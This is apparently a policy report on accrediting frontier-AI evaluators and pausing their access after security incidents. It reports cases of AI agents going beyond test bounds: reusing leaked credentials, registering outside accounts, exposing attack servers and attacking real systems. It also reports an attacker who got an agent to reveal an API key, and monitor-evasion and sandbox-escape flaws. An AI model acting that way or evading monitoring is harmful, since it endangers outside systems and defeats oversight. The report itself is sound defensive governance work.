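Under Article 36, the authority investigates and hears from the body before restricting its designation. This is fair to the body, but an investigation can take weeks, and a stolen key can be used immediately. The article gives the authority no express power to suspend the designation provisionally in the meantime. An accreditor for frontier evaluators would need either that power or an agreement that the developer will pause access during the investigation.

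Article 37 lets the Commission investigate doubts about a notified body and ask the member state to take corrective measures, including suspension. If the member state does not act, the Commission can suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation itself. A similar power over AI evaluators would be valuable, because a government might be reluctant to suspend a successful company based in its own country.

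None of this applies to someone merely because they test a frontier model. The outside assessments mainly concern biometric systems, such as remote identification of people, and even that market is at an early stage. The British Standards Institution launched its biometric assessment in October as a pilot while it seeks designation, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. The testing company DEKRA has accreditation from the Dutch Accreditation Council for the same work but has not announced a designation. The accreditor has found DEKRA competent, but a different authority grants the legal power to certify.

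### The EU code of practice

The Act deals with frontier models in its separate part on general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Article 55 requires their developers to evaluate the models and reduce the risks. Developers can use the code of practice to show that they comply, and Appendix 3.5 of its safety and security chapter covers independent external evaluators.

A developer that signs the code agrees to have adequately qualified outside evaluators test its model. It may do without them if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if the developer searched early and could not find anyone suitable. An adequately qualified evaluator must have expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models and appropriate information security protocols, and must have agreed to protect any commercially confidential information it receives.

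Under the code's security condition, a developer could reasonably conclude after an incident that an evaluator with poor control of its keys is no longer adequately qualified, and choose another. But the developer makes that judgement first, and the code gives the evaluator no hearing or appeal. If several evaluators had incidents at once, a developer might also use the exception for a failed search, saying that no qualified evaluator was left, and release its model without an outside test. The code would still require it to take the added uncertainty into account.

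The EU AI Office, which supervises these developers, can influence the choice indirectly. It is developing a system to score external evaluators on qualifications and independence, and presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. Its report on the workshop appeared in October alongside the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which says the Office's views may change. The published summary mentions domain expertise, evaluation skills and freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. It doesn't mention security, although security is part of being qualified under the code.

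An evaluator with a low score could lose most of its European work if developers expected the AI Office to discount its results, even though there is no accreditation to withdraw. The Office would then have close to an accreditor's power without an accreditor's procedures. If it goes ahead with scoring, it should include security, explain how an incident changes a score, and let the evaluator contest the change.

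The code sets firm deadlines for reporting incidents, but they apply to developers. Under Measure 9.3, a developer must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. A developer can't report a breach until it learns of it, and in July AISI took six days to tell OpenAI about its agents' behaviour. The deadline is therefore only useful if the evaluator's contract sets a shorter one for telling the developer.

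### California's two laws

California comes closest to having a public accreditor for frontier-model evaluators. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a compulsory register of AI auditors, and SB 813, which creates a voluntary higher tier. The state's Government Operations Agency will run both, and will designate members of the higher tier as independent verification organisations for their expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems.

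Nine days later, California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) brought the agency's deadlines forward. The order sets December 2027 as the date for opening the register, though a law-firm summary published by Mondaq (2026) gives both May and December 2027.

| Step | Deadline or start date in the law | Deadline under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria for verification organisations and the procedures for suspending them | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
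| Open the register of AI auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban unregistered auditors from covered audits | 1 January 2029 | No change |

SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the agency will have little to enforce until it has written the procedures. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so only the later statutory dates are binding.

#### Which evaluators the laws cover

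Both laws center on the "covered AI audit", which assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. This describes only part of what frontier evaluators do. It probably includes checking whether a developer followed its published safety framework, because a 2025 California law requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework and comply with it. Measuring how long a software task a model can complete, as METR does, is not obviously an audit of anyone's controls.

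It is less clear whether an organisation that only tests models can qualify under SB 813. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines a verification organisation as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits. But section 8898.4 says a verification organisation does not have to audit compliance with state law to register, so the agency will have to decide. If it accepts organisations that only test models, Irregular and METR could apply, because the definition of an auditor includes companies and non-profits. The definition does not mention government bodies, so AISI would probably remain ineligible.

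Neither law requires a developer to hire anyone. Under section 8898.4, developers need not engage a verification organisation or undergo an audit as a condition of operating in California. They have some reason to do so anyway, because an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant, but not conclusive, evidence if someone later sues over harm caused by the model.

#### Suspension and termination under SB 813

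Section 8898.1(b) tells the agency to develop procedures for deciding whether to suspend or terminate a designation. The procedures must take six matters into account:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in the application, audit reports or required disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- failure to keep adequate documentation
- conduct that reasonably calls the organisation's integrity, objectivity or competence into question
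- lapses in cybersecurity

The last item makes SB 813 unusually direct. An accreditor working from ISO/IEC 17011 has to connect a breach to a requirement that the organisation failed, whereas the California agency can start with the lapse itself. The law does not define "lapse", so the word could cover both METR's key to public models and a stolen key to an unreleased model with its safeguards off. The agency has to consider a lapse but does not have to suspend anyone for it, so the standard in practice will depend on the procedures due in May.

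Containment failures are harder to classify as cybersecurity lapses. Irregular's open internet connection was arguably one, since isolating the test machines was a security control. At AISI the connection was deliberate, and the failures were in the instructions, the monitoring and an outdated judgement of the risk. If AISI were a designated private company, the agency would do better to rely on the standards and competence grounds. The agency could avoid arguing over whether a containment failure counts as a cybersecurity lapse by defining containment failures as a separate factor to consider.

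Misrepresentation is a ground for suspension only in applications, audit reports and required disclosures. No rule required Irregular to publish its August post-mortem, so this ground does not cover it. If a voluntary statement of that kind were misleading, the agency could consider it only as conduct that called the organisation's integrity into question. A duty to report incidents would solve this, because the report would be a required disclosure and a false one would itself be a ground for suspension.

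SB 813 contains no such duty. A verification organisation must report to the agency and the legislature once a year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report covers its methods, changes to its governance and funding that bear on its independence, and changes to the information in its application. A theft of credentials might not fall under any of these, and if it did, the agency might still learn of it almost a year late. The organisation can also redact material to protect cybersecurity or trade secrets. It must describe and justify what it removed, as far as that is safe, and keep the full version for five years.

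Data security is also missing from the minimum criteria for designation, which cover expertise, staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the company under assessment. The agency may add criteria, and it should add data security. Otherwise it could designate an organisation without checking its security and then suspend it for a weakness that existed when it was designated.

The text does not mention reducing the scope of a designation or appealing a decision. An organisation could presumably ask a court to review a suspension, but that would be slow. A better option is for the agency to use section 8898.1(g), which directs it to align its procedures with existing audit and assurance standards as far as practicable. One such standard, ISO/IEC 17011, provides for both reduction and appeals. The agency could also designate organisations separately for different kinds of work, such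 as cyber tests and biological tests, and suspend one designation without affecting the other. Separate designations look safer, because a court might not accept a partial suspension under a law that mentions only suspension and termination.

An earlier version of the bill would have limited designations to renewable three-year periods, according to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The enacted text sets no term, so the agency has no automatic occasion to re-examine an organisation's security unless it creates one in its procedures.

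#### Removal from the register under AB 1405

AB 1405 gives the agency the blunter power to remove an auditor from the register. The official digest, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), states that the agency may investigate alleged violations, and that a violation is a ground for removal and referral to the Attorney General. Once registration becomes compulsory in 2029, a removed auditor will no longer be able to sell or conduct covered audits in California. Members of the public will be able to report misconduct, and registered auditors may not retaliate against employees who engage in protected whistleblowing. The whistleblower protection could matter a good deal for incidents that only insiders know about.

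The process is partly separate for accounting firms. If the agency finds that a licensed accounting firm has violated the law, it notifies the firm and the California Board of Accountancy. The Board then investigates and reports back, so two public bodies could examine the same breach.

The digest describes no duty to report security incidents or secure data, though the law may contain details that the digest omits. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances, but the digest of the enacted version no longer includes that ban. The closest requirement to incident notice is a duty to update registration details. According to Mondaq, auditors have 90 days to report a change that materially affects the information the agency publishes about them, such as their services or certifications. This might cover the loss of a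 security certificate, but almost certainly not a stolen key.

Auditors must also keep every audit report and its supporting documents for at least ten years. Those records will help anyone who later has to check whether a breach affected old audits. But an intruder could steal ten years of confidential evidence, which makes the apparent lack of a security duty harder to defend.

#### The November recommendations

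The executive order also called for proposals to strengthen the state's AI laws. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 16 November. It proposes licensed verification organisations that would carry out continuing assessments and give state regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The proposals have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them.

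CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that, under these proposals, the state could revoke the licence of an organisation that lacked sufficient independence or technical expertise. The article does not mention security as a ground for revocation. If the legislature writes a licensing law, it should keep the cybersecurity ground from SB 813, because the organisations would hold more sensitive material than before.

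Another recommendation would cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The current duty applies to developers, so evaluators would need a separate one. The panel also suggests that the state consider assigning evaluators to developers instead of letting developers hire them. That would make it harder for a developer to use a breach as a pretext, but the state would have to decide much faster whether an evaluator was still fit to work.

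### Two security schemes

Laboratories that test smart cards and other secure devices faced a similar problem before AI evaluators did, because they learn where the weaknesses are and a leak could help an attacker. The EU's Common Criteria scheme, set up by Regulation 2024/482, governs this work. A laboratory tests the product, a certification body issues the certificate, and a national cybersecurity authority supervises both.

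The scheme has two levels of assurance, "substantial" and "high". Every laboratory needs accreditation, and a laboratory that tests products at the high level also needs authorisation from the national authority under Article 22. To get it, the laboratory must show that it can judge a product's resistance to skilled and well-resourced attackers. Article 43 requires everyone involved to protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

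Under Article 60 of the EU Cybersecurity Act, the scheme's parent law, the national accreditation body can restrict, suspend or revoke the accreditation. Under Article 58, the national cybersecurity authority can do the same to the authorisation. When a laboratory breaks the rules, Article 31 of the scheme requires the authority to identify the certificates that may be affected and analyse the impact. The authority must then report the failure to the accreditation body where necessary and consider how the failure affects the authorisation.

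This two-part structure would suit AI evaluators. An accreditor could grant a basic accreditation for work with public models and require a separate authorisation for work with unreleased models or models without safeguards. METR already separates its data in roughly this way. After an incident like METR's exposed database, the accreditor could suspend the authorisation for sensitive work and leave everything else in force, without redefining the accreditation's scope under pressure.

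The scheme is a weaker model for incident reporting because its detailed reporting rules cover vulnerabilities in certified products, and it has no comparable rules for a break-in at the laboratory. It also leaves appeals against the loss of accreditation or authorisation largely to the accreditor's own process and national law.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is starting a Cyber Adversary Simulation scheme for companies whose work resembles Irregular's. These companies simulate cyberattacks on organisations such as operators of essential services to test their defences. The NCSC published the scheme's first documents in September 2026 and planned to launch a basic version in November, according to another law-firm summary on Mondaq (2026). The scheme doesn't cover evaluations of AI models, because the attackers are human professionals and the targets have agreed to the test.

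The scheme is strongest on what members must do before an incident. The company standard covers network security, cyber defence and staff responsibilities. Members must hold Cyber Essentials Plus, a UK security certification with a technical check. They must also register their engagements, report on them, limit subcontracting and take steps to reduce the risks of testing. The summary describes no penalties, appeals or specific duty to report a breach.

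Registering engagements is the part most worth copying. If AI evaluations had a similar register, an accreditor that heard about one open test environment at Irregular in July could have immediately seen which other developers, including Google, had used the company. The accreditor would have to protect the register because it would reveal who was testing which unreleased model.

### How the powers compare

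The EU rules and the general accreditation standards let the decision-maker remove part of an organisation's recognition. California's laws, which come closest to covering frontier evaluators, do not expressly allow this. This is a serious gap because a regulator that can only suspend an evaluator entirely or do nothing will probably do nothing in doubtful cases, especially if few other evaluators can do the work.

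Incident reporting is poor nearly everywhere. Some schemes require organisations to report significant changes, but none is known to set a short deadline for an evaluator to report its own breach, let alone a near miss. An accreditor can fix this without new legislation by adding a reporting duty to the accreditation agreement, with a deadline in hours for stolen credentials and models acting outside a test, and a longer one for near misses.

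| Rules | Who decides | Grounds | Partial restriction | Evaluator's duty to report incidents | Appeal | Cover frontier-model evaluators? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 and 17025 | The accreditor | Failure to meet requirements or follow accreditation rules; fraud or concealment starts withdrawal | Yes | Significant changes, without delay; no specific rule for breaches | Yes, through the accreditor | A model to copy |
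| EU AI Act, Article 36 | The national authority; the Commission can step in | Failure to meet requirements, including cybersecurity and confidentiality | Yes | Circumstances affecting the designation; no fixed deadline | A hearing before the decision; otherwise national law | A model to copy |
| EU code of practice, Appendix 3.5 | The developer, under AI Office supervision | Evaluator no longer adequately qualified or independent | Possible, through the choice of work | None for evaluators; developers have deadlines | None | Yes, but with no formal accreditation |
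| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | Six matters, including lapses in cybersecurity | Not mentioned | None; annual report only | Not mentioned | Probably, if they apply; procedures due by 1 May 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | Government Operations Agency, with the Board of Accountancy for accountants | Violation of the law | Not mentioned in the digest | None in the digest; 90 days to update registration details | Not mentioned in the digest | Only for covered audits; registration compulsory from 2029 |
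| EU Common Criteria scheme | The accreditation body and the national cybersecurity authority | Failure to meet requirements or obligations | Yes | No specific rule for breaches at a laboratory | Accreditor's process and national law | A model to copy |
| NCSC adversary simulation scheme | NCSC | Scheme standard and working practices; no penalties described | Not described | Engagement reports; no specific rule for breaches described | Not described | A model to copy |

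## Handling access while the incident is investigated

Existing rules are of little help in the first hours after an incident, and Hurel and colleagues describe decisions about access to frontier models as ad hoc. The procedure below is therefore a proposal based on what METR and AISI did in 2026 and the controls that Hurel and colleagues recommend. An accreditor could write it into its accreditation agreements, and evaluators and developers would also need it in their contracts.

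### The first steps, in order

| Step | Who does it | Suggested timing | What goes wrong if it comes late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Revoke exposed credentials and stop any test that is out of bounds | Whoever learns first, evaluator or developer | Immediately | The intruder or the model carries on |
| 2. Preserve logs and copy the affected machines | The evaluator; the developer keeps its own usage records | Before anyone wipes, rebuilds or reuses a machine | Nobody can establish how far the exposure went |
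| 3. Notify the accreditor and every developer that may be affected | The evaluator | Within 24 hours, even if the facts are incomplete | Other developers' keys and tests stay exposed |
| 4. Stop the affected class of work | The evaluator, or the developer by cutting access; the accreditor checks that the pause is wide enough | The same day | The same failure happens again |
| 5. List everything the evaluator still holds | The evaluator; each developer checks the list against its own records | Within three working days | Live keys and old transcripts go unnoticed |
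| 6. Set a review date | The accreditor, with the developers | Within the first week, for a date no more than 10 working days after the pause began | The pause drifts on without anyone having to justify it |

Different people can work on steps 2 and 3 at the same time, and the first notice shouldn't wait until someone has copied every machine.

After the March theft, METR followed roughly this order. It copied the compromised server, and copied the researcher's laptop before wiping it. Revoking the stolen API key alone would not have been enough. The attacker had obtained it by asking an AI agent on the server to reveal it, and had then added an SSH key, a login credential that allowed them to return. If METR had put a new API key on the same server, the attacker could have taken that one too.

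The owner of a compromised machine should copy it before wiping it. Wiping removes whatever the intruder installed and lets the owner get back to work, but it also destroys the best evidence of what else the intruder reached. Because METR and its consultant had material to examine, METR could argue that it had lost only one key. Without that evidence, a cautious developer would have to assume that the intruder had taken everything on the machine, and the pause would have to be wider and longer. Switching a machine off also clears its memory, which may hold traces of the intruder. If the delay is safe, investigators should disconnect the machine from the network and copy its memory before shutting it down.

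Investigators sometimes prefer to leave an intruder's access open for a while to watch what the intruder does. This might be defensible for a key that has a spending limit and only gives access to public models. It is too dangerous for a key to a model without safeguards, and the evaluator should revoke that key even if this warns the intruder.

In a containment failure, the evaluator has to stop the model first and then look for what it left behind. AISI isolated its machines quickly, but its agents had also acted elsewhere. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public. It also registered accounts with outside services and made a server inside the test environment reachable from the internet. An evaluator that revoked only its own keys would have missed the token and the accounts. Steps 1 and 5 therefore need to cover credentials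 and accounts that the model found or created, as well as those that people gave it.

#### Who needs to hear

The evaluator has to notify every developer that relied on the failed control, including those with no sign of harm. Irregular notified OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic. OpenAI says Irregular also told it about related incidents involving other developers in the same testing environment. Two days is fairly quick for a company that has to check its own logs, but a short warning on the first day would have been better, because another developer could have been running tests in the same environment without knowing it was open to the internet.

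In May 2026, someone compromised a cloud account belonging to Braintrust, whose evaluation platform holds customers' API keys. According to Secure Blink's *Braintrust confirms AWS cloud breach, issues emergency API key rotation alert* (2026), the company urged every customer to revoke and replace the keys stored on the platform, although it had confirmed only one affected customer. Braintrust supplies software and isn't an evaluator in the sense used here, but its reasoning applies to evaluators too. Replacing a key takes a customer perhaps an hour, while someone can use a stolen key that looks legitimate to do damage for weeks.

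Hurel and colleagues treat breach notification as a contractual duty for which evaluators and developers are jointly responsible. They suggest that contracts set a number of hours within which an evaluator must report a dangerous capability to the developer, but they suggest no deadline for reporting a breach, which contracts should also include. One party should be responsible for telling the accreditor, or each may assume that the other has done it. That party should be the evaluator, since it will usually be the only one that knows all the developers involved. If a developer discovers the problem first, as Anthropic did, it should tell the evaluator and the accreditor at the same time.

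#### What the evaluator still holds

The list in step 5 should cover live keys, transcripts, developers' documents, secret test tasks, backups, and copies held by contractors. It should say where each item is and who can reach it. METR's four categories of sensitivity are a good way to sort the list. The developer can then compare it with its own records of keys issued and documents sent. This matters because even a careful search can miss a set of files. In August, Anthropic found transcripts that its first search had missed.

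Hurel and colleagues recommend contract clauses that require the destruction of data, but an evaluator that obeyed such a clause during an investigation would destroy evidence. The developer should suspend the clause in writing until the investigation ends. Meanwhile, the evaluator can move the data to storage that only the investigators can open.

On the review date, someone must then decide whether to narrow, extend or end the pause. Ten working days is a judgement, chosen because outside evaluators may have only a week or a few weeks to test a model before its release. The accreditor should also ask what has changed, because the absence of further trouble is weak evidence that the problem is fixed. METR, for example, restored its transcript query function in May while the bug was still there.

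### Recording the pause as a precaution

When a pause begins, usually nobody can say who was at fault. In late July, before Anthropic accepted a share of the responsibility and acknowledged faults in its models' behaviour, an observer could easily have blamed Irregular alone. If a pause had been recorded then as a finding against Irregular, the record would have been at best incomplete.

The written record should state that the pause is a precaution and that nobody has yet been found at fault. It should identify the event, the credentials and work the pause covers, the work that can continue, who made the decision, and the review date. The evaluator's accreditation remains in force unless the accreditor separately decides otherwise.

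This wording matters because developers talk to one another, and an evaluator could lose most of its clients within days if a pause seems to assign blame. A contract might also allow a developer to terminate for a security failing, which would give the evaluator good reason to resist any pause that implied one. If the pause carries no blame, the evaluator can ask for it, and this will often be the quickest way to start one because the evaluator may be the first to know about the incident.

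A developer could also abuse the "precautionary" label to keep an unwelcome evaluator paused for months without having to prove anything. To prevent this, contracts should make a pause lapse at the review date unless the developer renews it in writing, with reasons and a copy to the accreditor. The accreditor couldn't force the developer to restore access after a renewal, but it could compare the reasons with the evidence. Repeated renewals with no open security question would suggest that security was not the real motive.

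### How much work to stop

A pause can cover one test environment, one level of access, or all of an evaluator's work. Its scope should depend on whether other work relies on the same failed control and whether the evaluator knows the extent of the exposure.

| | Extent of the exposure known | Extent still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Only one environment uses the failed control** | Pause that environment | Pause all work at the same access level until the evaluator has searched its logs |
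| **Several environments share the failed control** | Pause all work that depends on that control | Pause all work |

Pausing one environment disrupts the least work, but it depends on a correct diagnosis. Irregular blamed a single faulty scenario, but Anthropic's account contradicts this. An accreditor that accepted Irregular's account on the first day might have left other faulty environments running. When the parties disagree about whether other work relies on the same control, the accreditor should assume that it does until someone has tested this. In Irregular's case, this would have meant stopping all cyber tests that relied on the same internet controls, for every developer.

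Pausing one access level requires less certainty about the cause. When METR learned in May that hackers were targeting it, it turned off its staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out the scope of the attack. It could do this because it had information barriers between its categories of data. An evaluator that keeps everything in one place would have to stop everything. Access levels should reflect the sensitivity of the model and data as well as the depth of access.

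A complete stop is right if an intruder may have taken control of something all the work depends on, such as the system that manages staff logins, or if a repair has failed. Trajectory Labs had good evidence that it didn't understand its own controls when its agents reached Epoch AI's live website a second time, yet it took ten more days to suspend all its safety tests.

In doubtful cases, the evaluator should revoke keys widely, because doing so takes little effort and is easy to reverse. Stopping tests is more disruptive, and a test missed before a model's release may be of little use afterwards. The evaluator can replace all its keys on the first day and pause only the tests that depend on the failed control.

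### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July 2026. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported on 31 August that external cyber evaluations had resumed, so the pause lasted at most 39 days. This is the clearest public example of a developer stopping a whole class of outside tests because of a failure at one evaluator.

Anthropic had a sound reason to pause external cyber evaluations of pre-release models, not just those run by Irregular. It concluded that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and any partner running similar tests could have had the same weakness. Anthropic also briefly paused its internal cyber evaluations and stopped some higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

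During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier that watches for a model trying to escape its environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger isolation and searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations. It found several faulty configurations that models had used, but none had led to a compromise of outside systems. External tests resumed after Anthropic asked the organisations running them to commit to a set of containment practices.

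By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed its internal cyber evaluations and most training, but some high-risk training environments still needed a manual review or an improved classifier. A staged return is better than a single restart date because safer work can resume before the most difficult repairs are finished.

The scope of Anthropic's pause had a serious weakness. On 25 July, two days after the pause began, AISI started the evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards off, went out of bounds. The pause evidently did not cover this test, perhaps because Mythos 5 was no longer a pre-release model. A pause based on whether safeguards were off would have matched the danger more closely than one based on release date, although a developer may have less say over a government institute's tests than over a contractor's.

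Anthropic also restarted its own tests before it let outsiders restart theirs. This was probably sensible, since it could check its own machines first. But for part of the summer, Anthropic was the main judge of what its unreleased models could do in a cyberattack, which is what outside evaluation is supposed to prevent.

The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* criticizes Anthropic for not explaining its new safeguards in detail. That seems wrong, given how much Anthropic's own post describes. The article also criticizes Anthropic, fairly, for carrying out the review itself and deciding when testing could resume, with no independent regulator checking the environments. An accreditor could have checked a sample of the environments before the restart, and its approval would have meant more than Anthropic's own decision to the companies whose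 systems the models had attacked.

### Continuing under tighter custody

If the weak point is the evaluator's machines, the evaluator may be able to work on the developer's instead. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, worked this way at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. This was a pilot for embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside the company, and not a response to METR's security incidents. Its controls would still suit an evaluator under investigation.

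*External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes how METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, whom OpenAI staff accompanied on site. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they worked on OpenAI devices that stayed on the premises. They found a flaw that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring system. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to escape security restrictions and act with a user's full permissions. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

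These conditions would make both of METR's security failures hard to repeat. A researcher couldn't readily copy a key to a personal server, and sensitive transcripts couldn't end up in METR's public database. Hurel and colleagues recommend similar measures against model theft, including environments from which users can't export anything. The researchers will still remember what they learned after they leave, and Reuters reports that AI companies worry about embedded staff taking secrets to rivals.

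Under this arrangement, two researchers working for three weeks can't replace a programme that runs thousands of simulations. It also does little to correct flaws in an evaluator's test design. AISI's instructions would have been just as incomplete on an OpenAI laptop, although OpenAI could have controlled the internet connection. Someone also has to arrange the devices, escorts and permissions, so developers and evaluators should agree the terms in advance.

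#### Limits on publication

The pilot's more serious drawback was that the public could learn little from it. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. They gave OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information and could not independently disclose what it redacted. They said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

METR obtained better terms for its report on four developers in February and March, which stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers of the pilot's summary have no equivalent assurance. Working on site doesn't make limits on publication necessary, and they also occur in remote work, as when METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its remote evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Custody and publication are separate issues, and a security incident justifies tighter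 restrictions only on custody. An evaluator that has lost a key can reasonably accept restrictions on devices and copying, but it should not have to accept new restrictions on its conclusions. The accreditor should be able to read the full report.

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with four embedded assessors show some progress. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes the terms that Apollo Research announced. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that.

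Evaluators' access to OpenAI's staff remains narrow. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that interviews with employees help outsiders find what they have missed. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. These controls may protect trade secrets, but they would not stop an intruder who had stolen an evaluator's key. An accreditor should be wary of a developer that introduces such controls in response to a breach.

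Another approach relies on encryption. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested Google's Gemini on prompts Google could not see, without access to the model's weights. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), they used hardware attestation, in which a chip provides evidence of what code is running. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the results. It gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. This method would let an evaluator keep its tasks secret while working on a developer's hardware. It helps much less if an intruder is already inside the evaluator's systems, where the evaluator decrypts the results. MINT Research also notes that Google remained part of the chain of trust.

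### What a pause costs

UK police forces suspended submissions to Eurofins Forensic Services, a private company that analysed DNA, blood and other evidence, after ransomware hit it in June 2019. Press reports at the time estimated that Eurofins handled roughly half of outsourced forensic work and that the long stoppage created a backlog of about 20,000 samples. These figures are uncertain because they come from press coverage rather than an official inquiry. Police sent urgent cases to other laboratories and gradually resumed submissions to Eurofins. They were acting as customers protecting their evidence, much as a developer does when it pauses an evaluator's access.

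Such a backlog lasts much longer than the stoppage. Suppose, for example, that one evaluator does 40% of all frontier-model testing and stops for six weeks. The other evaluators normally do the remaining 60%, and each can do 10% more than usual.

- The stopped evaluator leaves 0.40 × 6 = 2.40 weeks of total work undone.
- The others make up 0.60 × 0.10 × 6 = 0.36 weeks.
- The backlog is 2.40 − 0.36 = 2.04 weeks of total work.

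When the evaluator returns, all the evaluators together can handle 110% of the incoming work, which reduces the backlog by a tenth of a week's work each week. Clearing the backlog of 2.04 weeks' work takes 2.04 ÷ 0.10 = 20.4 weeks, more than three times the length of the pause.

The result depends on how long the pause lasts and how much work it covers. In the third row below, the evaluator stops only a quarter of its work, which is 10% of the total, and all other teams, including its own unaffected ones, do 10% more.

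| Pause | Backlog, in weeks of total work | Time to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| All the evaluator's work, six weeks | 2.04 | About 20 weeks |
| All the evaluator's work, two weeks | 0.68 | About 7 weeks |
| A quarter of the evaluator's work, six weeks | 0.06 | About 4 days |
| All the evaluator's work, six weeks, and nobody else can do it | 2.40 | 60 weeks |

The third row is so low because other evaluators' spare capacity almost covers the loss. With 10% to spare, the field can absorb a stoppage of up to about 9% of its total work without a backlog. This favours narrow pauses, but only if evaluators can replace one another. The last row covers the case where they can't and the evaluator has to clear its own backlog by working at 110%. Frontier testing probably falls between these two cases, since an organisation that measures performance on software tasks can't quickly take over biological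 tests.

The calculation also holds only if the work can wait. A blood sample can usually stay in storage until a laboratory is ready, but a developer may release its model on schedule, too late for the missing test to inform that decision. When setting the extent and review date of a pause, the accreditor should therefore ask developers which releases are due in the next few weeks. Spare capacity should go first to the models that are closest to release and have the most dangerous suspected capabilities. If no other evaluator can do an important test in time, the developer should arrange supervised work on its own premises or delay the release.

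## Judging how serious an incident is

Once the evaluator has revoked the exposed keys and saved its logs, the accreditor should separately judge how much harm the incident has caused or may still cause, and what the failure reveals about the evaluator's future work.

The two judgements can differ widely. AISI found no real-world harm from its agents' behaviour in July, but only because people were careful. AISI says one member of the public was suspicious of an agent's code and opened it only in an isolated environment. Conversely, an intruder who exploits a previously unknown flaw in common software could do great damage to an evaluator with excellent security.

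In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) note that the reporting laws for developers in California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" by the same four categories, three of which require actual harm. They argue that the most worrying events, such as model theft, should be reportable even when nobody has been harmed. An accreditor that used the states' definition would have heard about few, if any, of the 2026 incidents at evaluators.

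The harm from an incident depends mostly on what material was exposed, whether anyone took it, and whether the exposure can be reversed. Future risk is better judged by which control failed, how long it took anyone to notice, whether the problem has recurred, and how open the evaluator was about it. Nobody has tested a formula for combining these factors, and a points system would let an evaluator's openness offset an irreversible loss.

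### What an outsider could reach, and what they took

The best evidence of exposure is a record of what a key or database gave access to. A label is weaker evidence because sensitive outputs can be stored in the wrong place, as they were in METR's database. The accreditor should ask the developer what permissions a stolen key had, and ask the evaluator for a list of the files that were accessible. In a containment failure, the list must also cover outside organisations' systems, credentials and data.

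Usage records, download logs, or stolen files that turn up elsewhere can prove that someone took the material. It is much harder to prove that nobody did, and evaluators usually say they have "no evidence of access". This can mean that investigators searched complete records and found nothing, or that they had almost nothing to search.

Suppose investigators think there is a 10% chance that an intruder copied a database, and then find no trace of copying in the logs.

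- If the logs would have recorded a copy nine times out of ten, the chance falls to (0.10 × 0.10) ÷ (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90), or about 1%.
- If the logs would have recorded it only three times out of ten, the chance falls to (0.10 × 0.70) ÷ (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90), or about 7%.

Without logs, the probability of access stays at 10%, although the evaluator could truthfully say it had no evidence of access. An accreditor should ask which actions the logs recorded, how long the evaluator kept them, and whether the intruder could have altered them. It can also ask the evaluator to repeat the suspected download on a copy of the system and check whether the logs record it.

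A reason to think the access would have failed is stronger evidence than logs that show no access. During AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol put a server containing attack code on the public internet. OpenAI says that the setup did not work and that there is no evidence any real system contacted the server. METR makes a similar argument about its May incident, saying that the attackers would have needed several unlikely steps. METR adds that they did not try the faulty query function again after it came back online, but that finding depends on the logs too.

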